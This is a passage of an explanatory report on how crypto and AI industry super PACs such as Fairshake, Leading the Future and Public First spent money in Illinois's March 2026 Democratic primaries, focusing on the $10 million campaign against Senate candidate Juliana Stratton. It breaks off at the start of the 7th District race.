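# AI and crypto super PAC spending in the March 2026 Illinois Democratic primaries

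## Super PACs, the industry groups and the open Illinois seats

Illinois held its congressional primaries on March 17, 2026. Political committees with money from the cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI) industries spent almost $20 million on the Democratic contests, according to CBS News' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in the Illinois primary elections*, and most of it went to efforts that failed. The largest was a $10 million campaign against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who won the nomination for US Senate. State Representative La Shawn Ford won a House nomination despite the crypto industry's opposition, and former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. lost despite an AI group's support. But State Senator Robert Peters, whom the crypto industry opposed, lost, and former congresswoman Melissa Bean won with support from both industries.

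### How a super PAC works

A political action committee, or PAC, collects money and spends it on elections. An ordinary PAC may give some of that money to candidates, but the law limits how much it can accept and how much it can give. Federal committees report their finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, unions and other PACs, but it may not contribute to a federal candidate, whether directly, in kind or through coordinated advertising.

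Super PACs date from 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to the Supreme Court's decision that January in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, which permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and to a later case, *SpeechNow v. Federal Election Commission*. A company cannot give its own funds to a congressional candidate, but it can give $25 million to a super PAC supporting that candidate.

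Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines these as spending that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate. The spender may not act in concert with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or at their request or suggestion. Candidates cannot direct this help or stop it, so a super PAC's support does not prove that the candidate sought it.

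The public learns about this spending quickly. The FEC's *48-hour reports* says that until the 20th day before an election, a PAC must file a report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. The FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods* lists the 24-hour period for Illinois as February 26 to March 15. Each report gives the amount, the date, the purpose (such as a television ad), the firm paid, and the candidate the spending supports or opposes. The committee must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that it acted independently.

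These reports made it possible to follow the spending in Illinois during the campaign, but they do not list donors. A voter in early March could find out that a group with an innocuous name had just bought a million dollars of advertising, but not who had funded it.

### Why donors can stay hidden until after the vote

Super PACs disclose their donors in periodic reports, which they can file on either of two schedules. A committee that files quarterly must file an extra report before a primary if it has new spending in that primary to disclose, according to an FEC notice for the Texas primary. The FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)* lists February 25 as the last day covered by the Illinois report and March 5 as its due date. A quarterly filer did not have to disclose anything it received from February 26 on until its next regular report, due April 15.

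A committee that files monthly does not have to file a pre-primary report. Its report on February fundraising and spending was due on March 20, three days after the Illinois primary.

A new group can legally keep its donors undisclosed until after the primary simply by raising its money in February and filing monthly. An older committee benefits much less from this timing because its earlier reports already list its regular donors.

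The other route is to give through another organization. A super PAC must name its donors, but the original source of the money may stay undisclosed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The usual intermediary is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which does not have to publish its donors. The nonprofit can also advertise in its own name. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, these ads can name a candidate and comment on the candidate's record, and as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to submit an annual tax filing with its total receipts. Both AI networks active in 2026 have such a nonprofit.

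### Fairshake and its 2024 record

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC. More than a dozen firms created it in 2023, but a CNBC story that NBC Miami carried in June 2024 traced around $155 million of the $160 million raised by then to just four companies: Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange; Ripple, a crypto payments firm; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and the trading firm Jump Crypto. Fairshake spends through an affiliate for each party, Protect Progress in Democratic contests and Defend American Jobs in Republican ones, but it also spends in its own name, as it did against Stratton.

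The network said it entered 2026 with more than $193 million in cash, Axios reported in *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). That was nearly $60 million more than it spent in all of 2024. Matos, in *Furious crypto lobbyists aim $193M war chest at Washington chokepoints*, counted $74 million of new money since July 2025: $25 million each from Coinbase and Ripple and $24 million from Andreessen Horowitz. The industry had already won a law on stablecoins, crypto tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. It now wanted Congress to settle whether the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates digital assets.

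Fairshake's spending in 2024 gave politicians, including Democrats considering crypto legislation in 2025, reason to take the $193 million seriously. In California's Senate primary, it spent $10.04 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, according to the filings tallied in ProPublica's *Fairshake Independent Expenditures*. One of its ads called her a "fake" and tried to tie her to a corrupt company. Porter lost. Fairshake then spent about $2.1 million against Jamaal Bowman of New York and $1.4 million against Cori Bush of Missouri, both sitting House Democrats, and both lost their primaries.

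Some politicians seem to have drawn this lesson even earlier. Democratic Senator Jon Tester of Montana said in 2022 that crypto did not "pass the smell test". By June 2024 he was in a hard reelection fight against a pro-crypto Republican, and he told reporters that he had an open mind about several crypto bills. He was also one of 11 Democrats who voted to overturn Securities and Exchange Commission guidance that the industry disliked. This is the kind of shift the industry was paying for, though it doesn't prove that Fairshake changed Tester's mind, since he had other reasons to move toward the center.

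Fairshake did lose primaries in 2024. CNBC counted 33 wins in 35 primaries as of late June. Follow the Crypto's *Elections*, a page that tracks the industry's spending race by race, lists four candidates backed by crypto committees who lost primaries that year: Dan Helmer, a Virginia Democrat who got almost $4 million in support; John Bradford, a North Carolina Republican; and two Arizonans, the Republican Blake Masters and the Democrat Andrei Cherny. Helmer and Bradford lost before CNBC made its count and the Arizonans lost after it, so the two sources are consistent. The full-year number for Fairshake alone is less certain, because Follow the Crypto combines all the industry's committees.

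Five House incumbents Fairshake had spent on also lost in the November general election: Yadira Caraveo of Colorado, Mary Peltola of Alaska, Michelle Steel and Mike Garcia of California, and Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon.

The crypto news site DL News called the 2024 results "near-perfect", which is fair for the primaries but overstates the group's power. On the June night when Bowman lost, candidates backed by Fairshake and its affiliates also won half a dozen other races, none of them competitive, according to CNBC. Bowman was in trouble over his criticism of Israel. A super PAC that mostly backs probable winners will have a strong record whether or not its ads move any votes, so the 2024 totals don't show how much Fairshake's ads mattered. Illinois was a better test, at least in the Senate race, because Fairshake spent eight figures on a contest whose outcome was in doubt.

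### Leading the Future and Think Big

Leading the Future is a super PAC network that applies Fairshake's method to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million behind it. Its best-known backers at launch were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. It supports candidates of both parties who favor what it calls a national regulatory framework for AI. NOTUS describes that phrase as a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws, which Congress twice declined to do in 2025.

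Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the start of 2026. In its FEC filing, the super PAC alone reported $50.3 million raised and $39.3 million on hand. Adding the affiliated super PACs brings the cash to $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

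Part of the gap is probably money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not report its balance to the FEC. Part may be money that donors had promised but not yet paid, since The American Prospect describes the $125 million as "commitments". For super PAC advertising, the relevant figure is $49.6 million, about a quarter of what Fairshake had.

Four people supplied nearly all of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each, as did Brockman and his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their gifts by the end of March, according to *Leading the Future*, a page in the campaign finance tracker that the AI news publication Transformer builds from FEC filings.

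Leading the Future pays for ads through two other groups, Think Big for Democratic contests and American Mission for Republican ones. It gave each group $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million on February 24, three weeks before the Illinois vote. According to Transformer's *Think Big*, the group had raised $25 million by mid-October 2026, all of it from Leading the Future except $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. In Illinois, Think Big backed two candidates, Jackson and Bean.

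Andreessen Horowitz gives to the crypto network Fairshake, and the firm's founders give to Leading the Future. The networks also share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, who is a spokesman for Fairshake and helps lead Leading the Future. The American Prospect reports that he modeled the AI effort on Fairshake's success in 2024. The networks can be seen as two campaigns with a major investor in common, so they may not be independent signs of what "the tech industry" wants.

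### Public First and Jobs and Democracy PAC

The AI industry's money went to opposing sides. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to support candidates who favor safety regulation of AI, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that operates alongside three super PACs: Public First, the lead committee; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democratic contests; and Defending Our Values, for Republican ones.

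At the start of 2026 this network was much smaller than the others. Public First had no cash on January 1, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), and it took in about $1.5 million over the next three months. On February 12 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models and competes directly with OpenAI, announced a much larger gift of $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. The announcement lists the policies that the gift should advance: transparency requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, no federal override of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts".

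Anthropic's gift to Public First Action came with a restriction that neither organization had disclosed before Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed it. When Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, it confirmed that Public First Action may not spend either gift on helping or hurting candidates at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026). Most readers had thought Anthropic was paying for a rival set of super PACs, and much of the press reported it that way. CBS News, for example, described Jobs and Democracy PAC as funded by Anthropic, which is wrong or at least far too simple.

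Anthropic gave no reason for the limit. One possible reason is the federal ban on political spending by government contractors, which the Washington Examiner had raised in *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*.

Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gift can indirectly help the network's election work by paying for a nonprofit's public education, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. People at the company have also given to the super PACs directly. After the Illinois vote, between April and June, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and several employees gave six-figure sums or more. Jobs and Democracy PAC gets most of its money from Public First Action, whose other donors can remain anonymous.

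It is doubtful that any of this reached Illinois. CBS News reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against Jackson, but Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* has no entry for him, and the candidates it lists account for essentially all of the committee's reported spending. Most of the network's growth came later. By June 30, Public First Action claimed more than $80 million in donations, a quarter of it from the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

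### Why so many seats were open

Illinois attracted these groups because one retirement opened three seats. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, decided to give up his Senate seat after 30 years in the Senate and 44 in Congress. Two Chicago-area House members, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly, ran for it, which meant giving up their House seats. Two more Chicago-area Democrats in the House, Danny Davis and Jan Schakowsky, were retiring, according to WBEZ, the city's public radio station. Outside groups fought over all five seats.

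| Seat | Who was leaving | Some of the leading Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | Dick Durbin, retiring | Juliana Stratton, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Robin Kelly |
| 2nd District | Robin Kelly, running for Senate | Donna Miller, Jesse Jackson Jr., Robert Peters |
| 7th District | Danny Davis, retiring | La Shawn Ford, Melissa Conyears-Ervin |
| 8th District | Raja Krishnamoorthi, running for Senate | Melissa Bean, Junaid Ahmed |
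| 9th District | Jan Schakowsky, retiring | Daniel Biss, Laura Fine, Kat Abughazaleh |

An open seat is more valuable to a super PAC than most other seats. No incumbent is running with a well-known name and years of favors to call in, many of the candidates are unknown to most voters, and the winner may hold the seat for decades.

The Democratic primary effectively decided who would win these seats. Bloomberg Government's *Super PACs Swarm Illinois Democratic Primary* (2026) called the winners "shoo-ins in November". Any Illinois voter may ask for a Democratic ballot, as Shaw Local's *Everything you need to know for the March 2026 Illinois primary* (2025) explains, but far fewer people vote in a primary than in a general election. Illinois, unlike Texas or North Carolina, has no runoff, so a candidate in a crowded field can win with a third of the vote or less. A few thousand votes can decide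 who represents a district, and an advertising budget that could sway such a primary would have trouble affecting a November race between the parties.

In January two new super PACs, Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now, appeared in Chicago with millions of dollars and no known donors. They backed Fine, Bean and Miller, three moderates whose opponents were sharp critics of Israel, but their ads were about health care, abortion providers and Donald Trump and did not mention Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Major ad buys boost moderates facing anti-Israel challengers in Chicago-area House races*. The groups were rumored to be connected to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby whose own super PAC, United Democracy Project, was openly spending about $5 million in the 7th District, mostly for Conyears-Ervin. New filings on March 20, three days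 after the vote, confirmed the connection. United Democracy Project had supplied $5.3 million of the $14.1 million that the two groups raised, NBC News reported in *AIPAC super PAC funded big-spending Illinois groups*. The two groups sometimes supported the same candidates as the tech industry groups and sometimes supported their opponents. In the 8th District, Elect Chicago Women and Think Big both supported Bean, but in the 2nd, Affordable Chicago Now spent nearly $4.4 million on Miller, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, while Think Big paid for ads for Jackson.

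## The Senate race: $10 million against Juliana Stratton

Fairshake and its affiliate Protect Progress spent a little over $10 million against Juliana Stratton, far more than they spent in any other Illinois race. Stratton had never held federal office, so she had not voted on the industry's bills, and she had said little about crypto. She won the nomination with 40.4% of the vote.

### The candidates and their records on crypto

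Stratton, a lawyer, served two years in the Illinois House before she became Governor JB Pritzker's lieutenant governor in 2019. She ran as a Washington outsider, promised to take no money from corporate PACs, and called for a $25 minimum wage and the abolition of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. ICE had carried out a large operation in Chicago the previous fall, and all three leading candidates campaigned against the agency.

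Raja Krishnamoorthi had represented a suburban Chicago district in the US House since 2017 and had more than $19 million in the bank before he entered the Senate race in May 2025. Robin Kelly, a House member since 2013 and a former chair of the state Democratic Party, never raised enough money to get out of third place.

The candidates agreed on most policy. Roll Call's *Illinois Lt. Gov. Juliana Stratton wins Democratic primary for Durbin's seat* (2026) described a contest fought "more on style than substance". The candidates argued instead about who was funding one another's campaigns, and Fairshake's ads became part of that argument as soon as they aired.

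Krishnamoorthi was the pro-crypto candidate in the race. In 2025 he voted for both of the industry's major bills, the GENIUS Act and the CLARITY Act, according to DL News' *Crypto PACs get first big 2026 test with Illinois primary* (2026). In a questionnaire from Stand With Crypto, a Coinbase-backed advocacy group that grades politicians from A to F, he said that he had bought crypto, believed in self-custody (holding one's own coins instead of leaving them with an exchange), and opposed regulators pushing banks to drop lawful crypto customers. The group rated him "strongly" supportive. Early in the race, Follow the Crypto's *Illinois* listed $22,000 in direct support for him from Andreessen Horowitz, Coinbase, Solana Labs and one other company, or from their executives.

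Kelly's record looks less favorable to crypto. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* lists House Democrats who backed crypto legislation, including Krishnamoorthi but not Kelly. Several people on the list left the House in January 2025, so it must cover an earlier vote than those on GENIUS and CLARITY.

Stand With Crypto gave Stratton an F. Molly White, a critic of the industry who built the Follow the Crypto tracker, pointed out that the group based the grade on one statement and no votes. In that statement, a March 3 post, Stratton complained that "MAGA-backed crypto bros" were putting $7 million into stopping her. Fairshake's ads had started five days earlier, so the F can't be the reason for the ads, and if anything the ads led to the F.

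### The two bills and the value of a Senate seat

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, regulates stablecoins. It limits who may issue them in the United States and requires issuers to hold a dollar in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of coins.

The CLARITY Act covers most other tokens. Existing law is unclear about when a token is a security, like a share of stock, and when it is a commodity, like wheat. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities. It requires detailed disclosure and had sued both Coinbase and Ripple. The bill would put much of the trading in tokens under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency that the industry generally prefers. The SEC would keep its authority over token sales that raise money from investors. The bill would create the first federal framework for the crypto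 sector as a whole, according to *This bill could reshape crypto in America* (Nam, 2026).

The House took up both bills in the same week of July 2025. The consumer group Public Citizen had urged members to reject them, arguing in *House consideration of cryptocurrency bills* (2025) that they would "legitimize the cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme" and leave more Americans open to scams. GENIUS, which the Senate had already passed, became law. CLARITY passed the House but still needed to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed seven Democrats, the number in the headline of Common Dreams' *Will 7 Senate Democrats Join GOP to Advance Trump's Crypto Grift Legislation?* (2026).

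That arithmetic made Democratic senators valuable to the industry, but one more vote would not have advanced the crypto bill in September 2026. The Senate Banking Committee had approved the bill in May, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Are Any Democrats Supporting a Bill*. Public Citizen's *Senate Rejects Corrupt Crypto Bill* reported that the full Senate refused to advance it on September 15 by 49 to 50. The bill needed 60 votes, and the winner in Illinois would not take office until January 2027.

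So the seat's value to the industry was long-term: whoever won it could be a friendly or hostile vote on every later crypto bill.

### Why Fairshake chose Stratton

Fairshake declined to explain its choice. In the Washington Examiner's *Crypto cash floods Illinois Senate race as super PACs escalate attacks*, White compared Stratton to Katie Porter, whom Fairshake had attacked in California's 2024 Senate primary. Porter had not been especially outspoken about crypto either, but Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the industry's best-known opponent in Congress, had endorsed both women. White thought Warren's endorsement was enough reason for Fairshake to oppose Stratton, and that the industry cared more about keeping out possible critics than about who won instead.

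A simpler explanation is that Fairshake wanted Krishnamoorthi to win because he had voted as it wanted, so it attacked the rival most likely to beat him. *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois* (Weigel, 2026) describes the spending as late help for Krishnamoorthi. Either motive would have led to nearly the same ads, and Fairshake may well have had both.

### The spending, from late February to the vote

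Fairshake's first online ads ran on February 26, according to Follow the Crypto's *Illinois Senate election*. By the next day it was airing an anti-Stratton ad. Rich Miller, who runs the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax, posted the ad.

Fairshake released new sets of online ads on March 6 and March 10, but all the ads that Follow the Crypto logged from Google's ad archive cost only about $25,000 to $32,000 in total. Nearly all the rest of the money went to television. Fairshake bought large blocks of time on Chicago's Fox 32 and ABC 7, and several of its ads sometimes ran in the same commercial break.

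On March 4, Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* quoted a Stratton spokesperson who put Fairshake's reservations at over $7 million and called them the group's largest investment in any race in the country. A reservation is ad time booked with a station, which the buyer can still change, so the total reserved is usually higher than the spending reported to the FEC at that point. This is why *Outside groups spending big on Illinois Senate race* (Szalinski and Moore, 2026) could give a lower figure six days later, of more than $5.5 million from the two crypto committees together.

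The reported total then rose quickly. On March 13, Axios' *Illinois' $50 million primary experiment* (2026) cited $7.7 million in television ads, a figure from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. On March 16, the day before the vote, DL News reported $9.9 million, based on FEC filings. These totals lagged behind the spending. The itemized filings on Follow the Crypto contain no Fairshake purchase against Stratton dated after March 10, so the group had committed its money at least a week before the primary.

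Protect Progress spent much less, supporting Kelly and Krishnamoorthi and opposing Stratton. On March 10 it reported ad buys of $154,000 for Kelly and $90,505 against Stratton. On primary day, *Crypto Money Targets Illinois Democratic Primary in Fight To Shape Next Congress* (2026) gave its totals as $285,008 for Kelly and $119,643 against Stratton. The American Prospect (2026) instead gave $277,000 for Kelly, $163,639 against Stratton and $30,183 for Krishnamoorthi. The lower figure for spending against Stratton is probably right, because it equals the sum of the five itemized entries.

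Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Stratton. Fairshake itself spent about $9.9 million, and the total passes $10 million only if its affiliate's spending against her is included.

These filings also show that Protect Progress paid for ads supporting both of Stratton's main opponents, while Fairshake's own money in this race went only to attacks. The supportive ads cost about $315,000 together, or three cents for every dollar the network spent against Stratton. They correct a March 4 Axios report that Fairshake was not backing Krishnamoorthi and did not formally support candidates.

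### What the ads said about Stratton

One Fairshake ad tied Stratton to Michael Madigan, who ran the Illinois House for most of four decades. A federal jury convicted him of bribery and other crimes in 2025. Stratton did have a connection to Madigan. When a Capitol Fax reader was surprised to hear that she had backed him, Miller answered, "He got her elected in the first place," referring to her first race, for the state House in 2016.

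Another attack concerned a donation from CoreCivic, a private prison company with ICE contracts, to the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, which supported Stratton. CoreCivic did not give the money to Stratton directly, and she said the association had already decided to return it when the ads began. She was still vulnerable to the attack because she was running on abolishing ICE and had criticized Krishnamoorthi for taking money from an executive of another ICE contractor.

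White said that none of the ads she had seen mentioned or alluded to crypto, and Axios found the same. DL News' *Crypto loses Illinois Senate vote but Fairshake Super PAC vows to fight* (2026) said the ads framed Stratton as hostile to digital assets, which seems to be a mistake.

Protect Progress's ads for Kelly were positive. Some used clips of former President Barack Obama praising her and noted her support from the Congressional Black Caucus.

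The comments under Miller's post on the first ad suggest how it could hurt or help Stratton. One reader, new to Illinois, had been leaning toward her but was reconsidering because of Madigan. Another said the crypto industry's targeting of Stratton might have won her their vote. Readers of a site for political insiders are not typical voters, though, and a third commenter doubted that most people who saw the ad would learn who had paid for it.

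### The theory that helping Kelly would split Stratton's vote

Stratton and Kelly are both Black women with support on Chicago's South Side and in the southern suburbs. Szalinski and Moore reported that many political insiders expected a stronger Kelly to take votes mostly from Stratton. That split stood to help Krishnamoorthi, whose support had stopped growing. His campaign's internal polls put him between the mid-30s and the low 40s, a share that could easily win a three-person race but would lose a two-person one.

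The record of who spent what is clear. Besides Protect Progress, two other groups were helping Kelly and attacking Stratton at the same time:

- The Indian American Impact Fund, whose parent organization had endorsed Krishnamoorthi and which shares many donors with his campaign, had spent $750,000 by March 10 and nearly $1 million by the primary.
- Progressive Values Illinois, which had the backing of Krishnamoorthi supporters, had spent $303,541 on mailers by March 10.

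Krishnamoorthi's own supporters had little apparent reason to pay to promote Kelly unless they expected it to hurt Stratton, so the theory is close to proven for these two groups.

The case against the crypto network is weaker. The American Prospect wrote only that its pro-Kelly ads "may also be serving the same function". Fairshake did not discuss its strategy, and no document or witness has shown that it meant to split the vote. The best evidence of such a plan is how Protect Progress divided its money. It spent about nine times as much on Kelly, a distant third with no obvious record as a crypto ally, as on Krishnamoorthi, who had voted for the industry's bills and was leading most polls. A group that only wanted to reward its allies would have spent more on Krishnamoorthi. But Kelly was a sitting congresswoman backed by the Black Caucus, and $285,000 is a cheap way for an industry to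 gain goodwill in Congress.

The insiders' assumption about Kelly's voters seems to have been correct. On February 23 and 24, Public Policy Polling, a Democratic firm, asked the same 546 likely voters about the race with and without Kelly. Krishnamoorthi led Stratton by 29% to 27% with Kelly included, but Stratton led by 37% to 32% without her, a gain of ten points for Stratton and three for Krishnamoorthi. The lieutenant governors' association apparently paid for the poll, which had a margin of error of about four points, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

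But there is little sign that the ads lifted Kelly. In the same firm's poll of March 9 and 10, she had 13% of all voters, or 17% once the undecided quarter is excluded. She finished with 18.3%. She did better in Chicago, with about 25% of the election-night count, but Stratton still won the city with about 44%, to Krishnamoorthi's 23%.

### The argument over whose donors were worse

Stratton responded to the first Fairshake ad the day it aired, calling an "emergency press conference" in Chicago's Daley Plaza for noon on February 27. She described Fairshake as a "MAGA-backed special interest" and challenged Krishnamoorthi to call for the ads to come down. She said that if he wouldn't, voters would know where he stood. *Statewide stuff* (Miller, 2026) includes her remarks and a transcript of the questions.

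The campaign slogan "MAGA-backed" had some basis, but it was based on only part of Fairshake's donor list. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm is one of Fairshake's main funders, had given $11 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to a New York Times report that Szalinski and Moore cite. Fairshake also has other large donors and supports candidates of both parties.

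At the press conference, a reporter noted that Stratton was citing a poll paid for by the lieutenant governors' association, which took corporate money. Stratton replied that the association was returning "those funds", and that Krishnamoorthi was different because he had personally called donors such as the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company that works for ICE. Another reporter asked whether Illinois Future PAC, the main super PAC behind her, should return $1 million from Jennifer Pritzker, a former Trump supporter and relative of the governor. Stratton said that she could not coordinate with the group. The same rule applied to Krishnamoorthi and Fairshake, but she had just asked him to make a similar public demand.

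Krishnamoorthi's campaign accused Stratton of hypocrisy and said her staff had cut the event's livestream when a reporter raised the subject. That day, the campaign released an online ad built around a radio interview in which she had struggled to explain where her PAC money came from. Krishnamoorthi's spokesperson later said that Stratton had taken nearly $250,000 in corporate contributions and relied on "dark money super PACs".

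*Stratton defeats Krishnamoorthi with help from Chicago, downstate voters* (Szalinski, Moore and Schweikert, 2026) reports that Krishnamoorthi received more than $90,000 from people with ties to Trump. Nearly $30,000 of it came from Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, and Krishnamoorthi gave an equal amount to immigrant rights groups. Andreessen had also donated to him. Krishnamoorthi told the Washington Post that on crypto he was not beholden to "any one person or one group of people".

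In an ad released on March 10, Kelly pushed over a television showing her rivals' attacks and said both of them should tell their super PACs to "take a hike". By then, Protect Progress had reported spending $89,900 to support her. Miller added that Kelly had first won her House seat in 2013 largely because Michael Bloomberg's super PAC spent $2.3 million on that race.

Warren came to Chicago for a Stratton rally on the Friday before the vote. She called Illinois the test of whether donors could "buy the candidate they want". By then Stratton's team had been campaigning against Fairshake's spending for two weeks.

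### Pritzker's money and Krishnamoorthi's

Unlike Porter in 2024, Stratton had a billionaire governor, JB Pritzker, on her side. She was a weak fundraiser, and federal law limits how much one person can give to a candidate's campaign, so Pritzker gave to Illinois Future PAC instead.

Illinois Future PAC had spent at least $11.8 million by March 10. Its report to the FEC lists $12.2 million in independent expenditures for the year as of March 31. Of the $5.9 million it spent in March, roughly $3.3 million went to ads about Stratton and $2.6 million to ads about Krishnamoorthi.

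Pritzker appears to have given the group $10 million, though news reports usually put the figure at $5 million or "at least" that much. *Pritzker-backed Super PAC goes negative on Krishnamoorthi* (Miller, 2026) reported on February 23 that the group had already disclosed $5 million from him. The FEC report shows two further gifts, $3.5 million on February 26 (the day Fairshake's first ads appeared) and $1.5 million on March 3. It lists these as his only contributions of 2026, so the earlier $5 million must date from 2025. The next-largest donor in the report was a political committee of the Service Employees International Union, which gave $150,000.

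Illinois Future's early ads promoted Pritzker's endorsement of Stratton and her pledge to abolish ICE. On February 23 the group began attacking Krishnamoorthi with an ad called "Sold Us Out", which criticized him for taking donations from an ICE contractor and voting to fund and "honor" the agency. His campaign called the ad misleading. A later Illinois Future ad described him as "for sale".

Krishnamoorthi still outspent everyone. He had advertised on television continuously since July 2025, starting more than six months before any other campaign or outside group.

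| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Source and date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi's campaign | Its own ads | More than $28 million | Axios, March 13 |
| Illinois Future PAC | For Stratton, against Krishnamoorthi | $12.2 million | FEC report, March 31 |
| Fairshake | Against Stratton | $9.9 million | DL News, March 16 |
| Stratton's campaign | Its own ads | About $1 million | Axios, March 13 |
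| Kelly's campaign | Its own ads | About $1 million | Axios, March 13 |
| Indian American Impact Fund | For Kelly, against Stratton | Nearly $1 million | The American Prospect, March 17 |
| Protect Progress | For Kelly and Krishnamoorthi, against Stratton | About $0.4 million | The American Prospect, March 17, and itemized filings |
| Progressive Values Illinois | For Kelly, against Stratton | $0.3 million | Szalinski and Moore, March 10 |

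Illinois Future spent roughly as much supporting Stratton as Fairshake spent opposing her. She won even though Krishnamoorthi's campaign and the groups attacking her together spent about $39 million, around three times what she and Illinois Future spent on ads.

### The result, and what the polls can show

Stratton received 507,689 votes (40.4%), Krishnamoorthi 411,150 (32.7%) and Kelly 229,788 (18.3%). Seven other candidates shared the rest, led by Kevin Ryan, a former teacher, with 4.9%. Krishnamoorthi won most of the suburban counties around Chicago, but Stratton roughly tied him in suburban Cook County and did better than expected downstate, including in Springfield and Champaign-Urbana. Stratton won the general election in November.

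Public Policy Polling surveyed the race repeatedly, which makes its results the easiest to compare over time. All figures are percentages.

| Dates | Krishnamoorthi | Stratton | Kelly | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 25–26, 2025 | 33 | 18 | 8 | 41 |
| December 8–9, 2025 | 32 | 20 | 9 | 39 |
| February 2–3, 2026 | 34 | 23 | 8 | 37 |
| February 23–24, 2026 | 29 | 27 | 13 | 31 |
| March 2–3, 2026 | 30 | 33 | 11 | 26 |
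| March 9–10, 2026 | 30 | 32 | 13 | 25 |
| Certified result | 32.7 | 40.4 | 18.3 | |

Stratton was gaining before Fairshake's first ad, and she kept her gains afterward instead of collapsing as the industry presumably hoped. Her rise may also explain Fairshake's timing, since she became a threat to Krishnamoorthi only in February.

The polls don't rule out an effect from the ads, since Stratton might have won by more without them. Her support in this series was flat between the two March polls, when Fairshake's ads were running heavily. The ads may have kept her from gaining, or the flat result may just be noise. Illinois Future was also spending millions in those weeks, so even a clear change would have been hard to attribute to either group.

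Other pollsters disagreed about who was ahead. In the first week of March, Change Research had Krishnamoorthi leading by ten points, while Public Policy Polling had Stratton leading by three. Victory Research had him ahead by three in a poll that ended two days before the vote, which Stratton won by almost eight. Errors this large would hide a two- or three-point effect from Fairshake's ads. They also leave no good way to test whether the ads backfired by giving Stratton an enemy to run against.

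Weigel judged that Pritzker's money was decisive, and the timing partly supports him. Szalinski and colleagues date Stratton's real gains to January, when Illinois Future started advertising for her. Before that, many voters had seen months of Krishnamoorthi's ads and none of hers. But Krishnamoorthi also faced bad headlines about his Trump-linked donors in January, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

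Illinois Future probably got more for its money than Fairshake did, because it was introducing a candidate many voters didn't know. Fairshake arrived less than three weeks before the vote, when some commercial breaks on Chicago television already consisted entirely of political ads. Krishnamoorthi's own campaign had also reached the point where more spending did little, and he stayed in the 30s in most polls.

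## The 7th District: Fairshake against La Shawn Ford

Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million attacking La Shawn Ford, a state representative from Chicago's West Side who was running for the open House seat in the 7th District. Its motive was clearer than in the Senate race, because Ford had voted in 2025 for a state law regulating crypto companies. He won the primary with just under 24% of the vote.

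### Thirteen Democrats for Danny Davis's seat

The 7th District covers parts of downtown Chicago, the South and West Sides and the western suburbs (Horng, 2026, *LaShawn Ford projected to win Democratic nomination*). Danny Davis had held the seat for about 30 years, and 13 Democrats ran to replace him. Ford, a real estate broker and former teacher, had served in the Illinois House since 2007. His main rival was Melissa Conyears-Ervin, Chicago's city treasurer.

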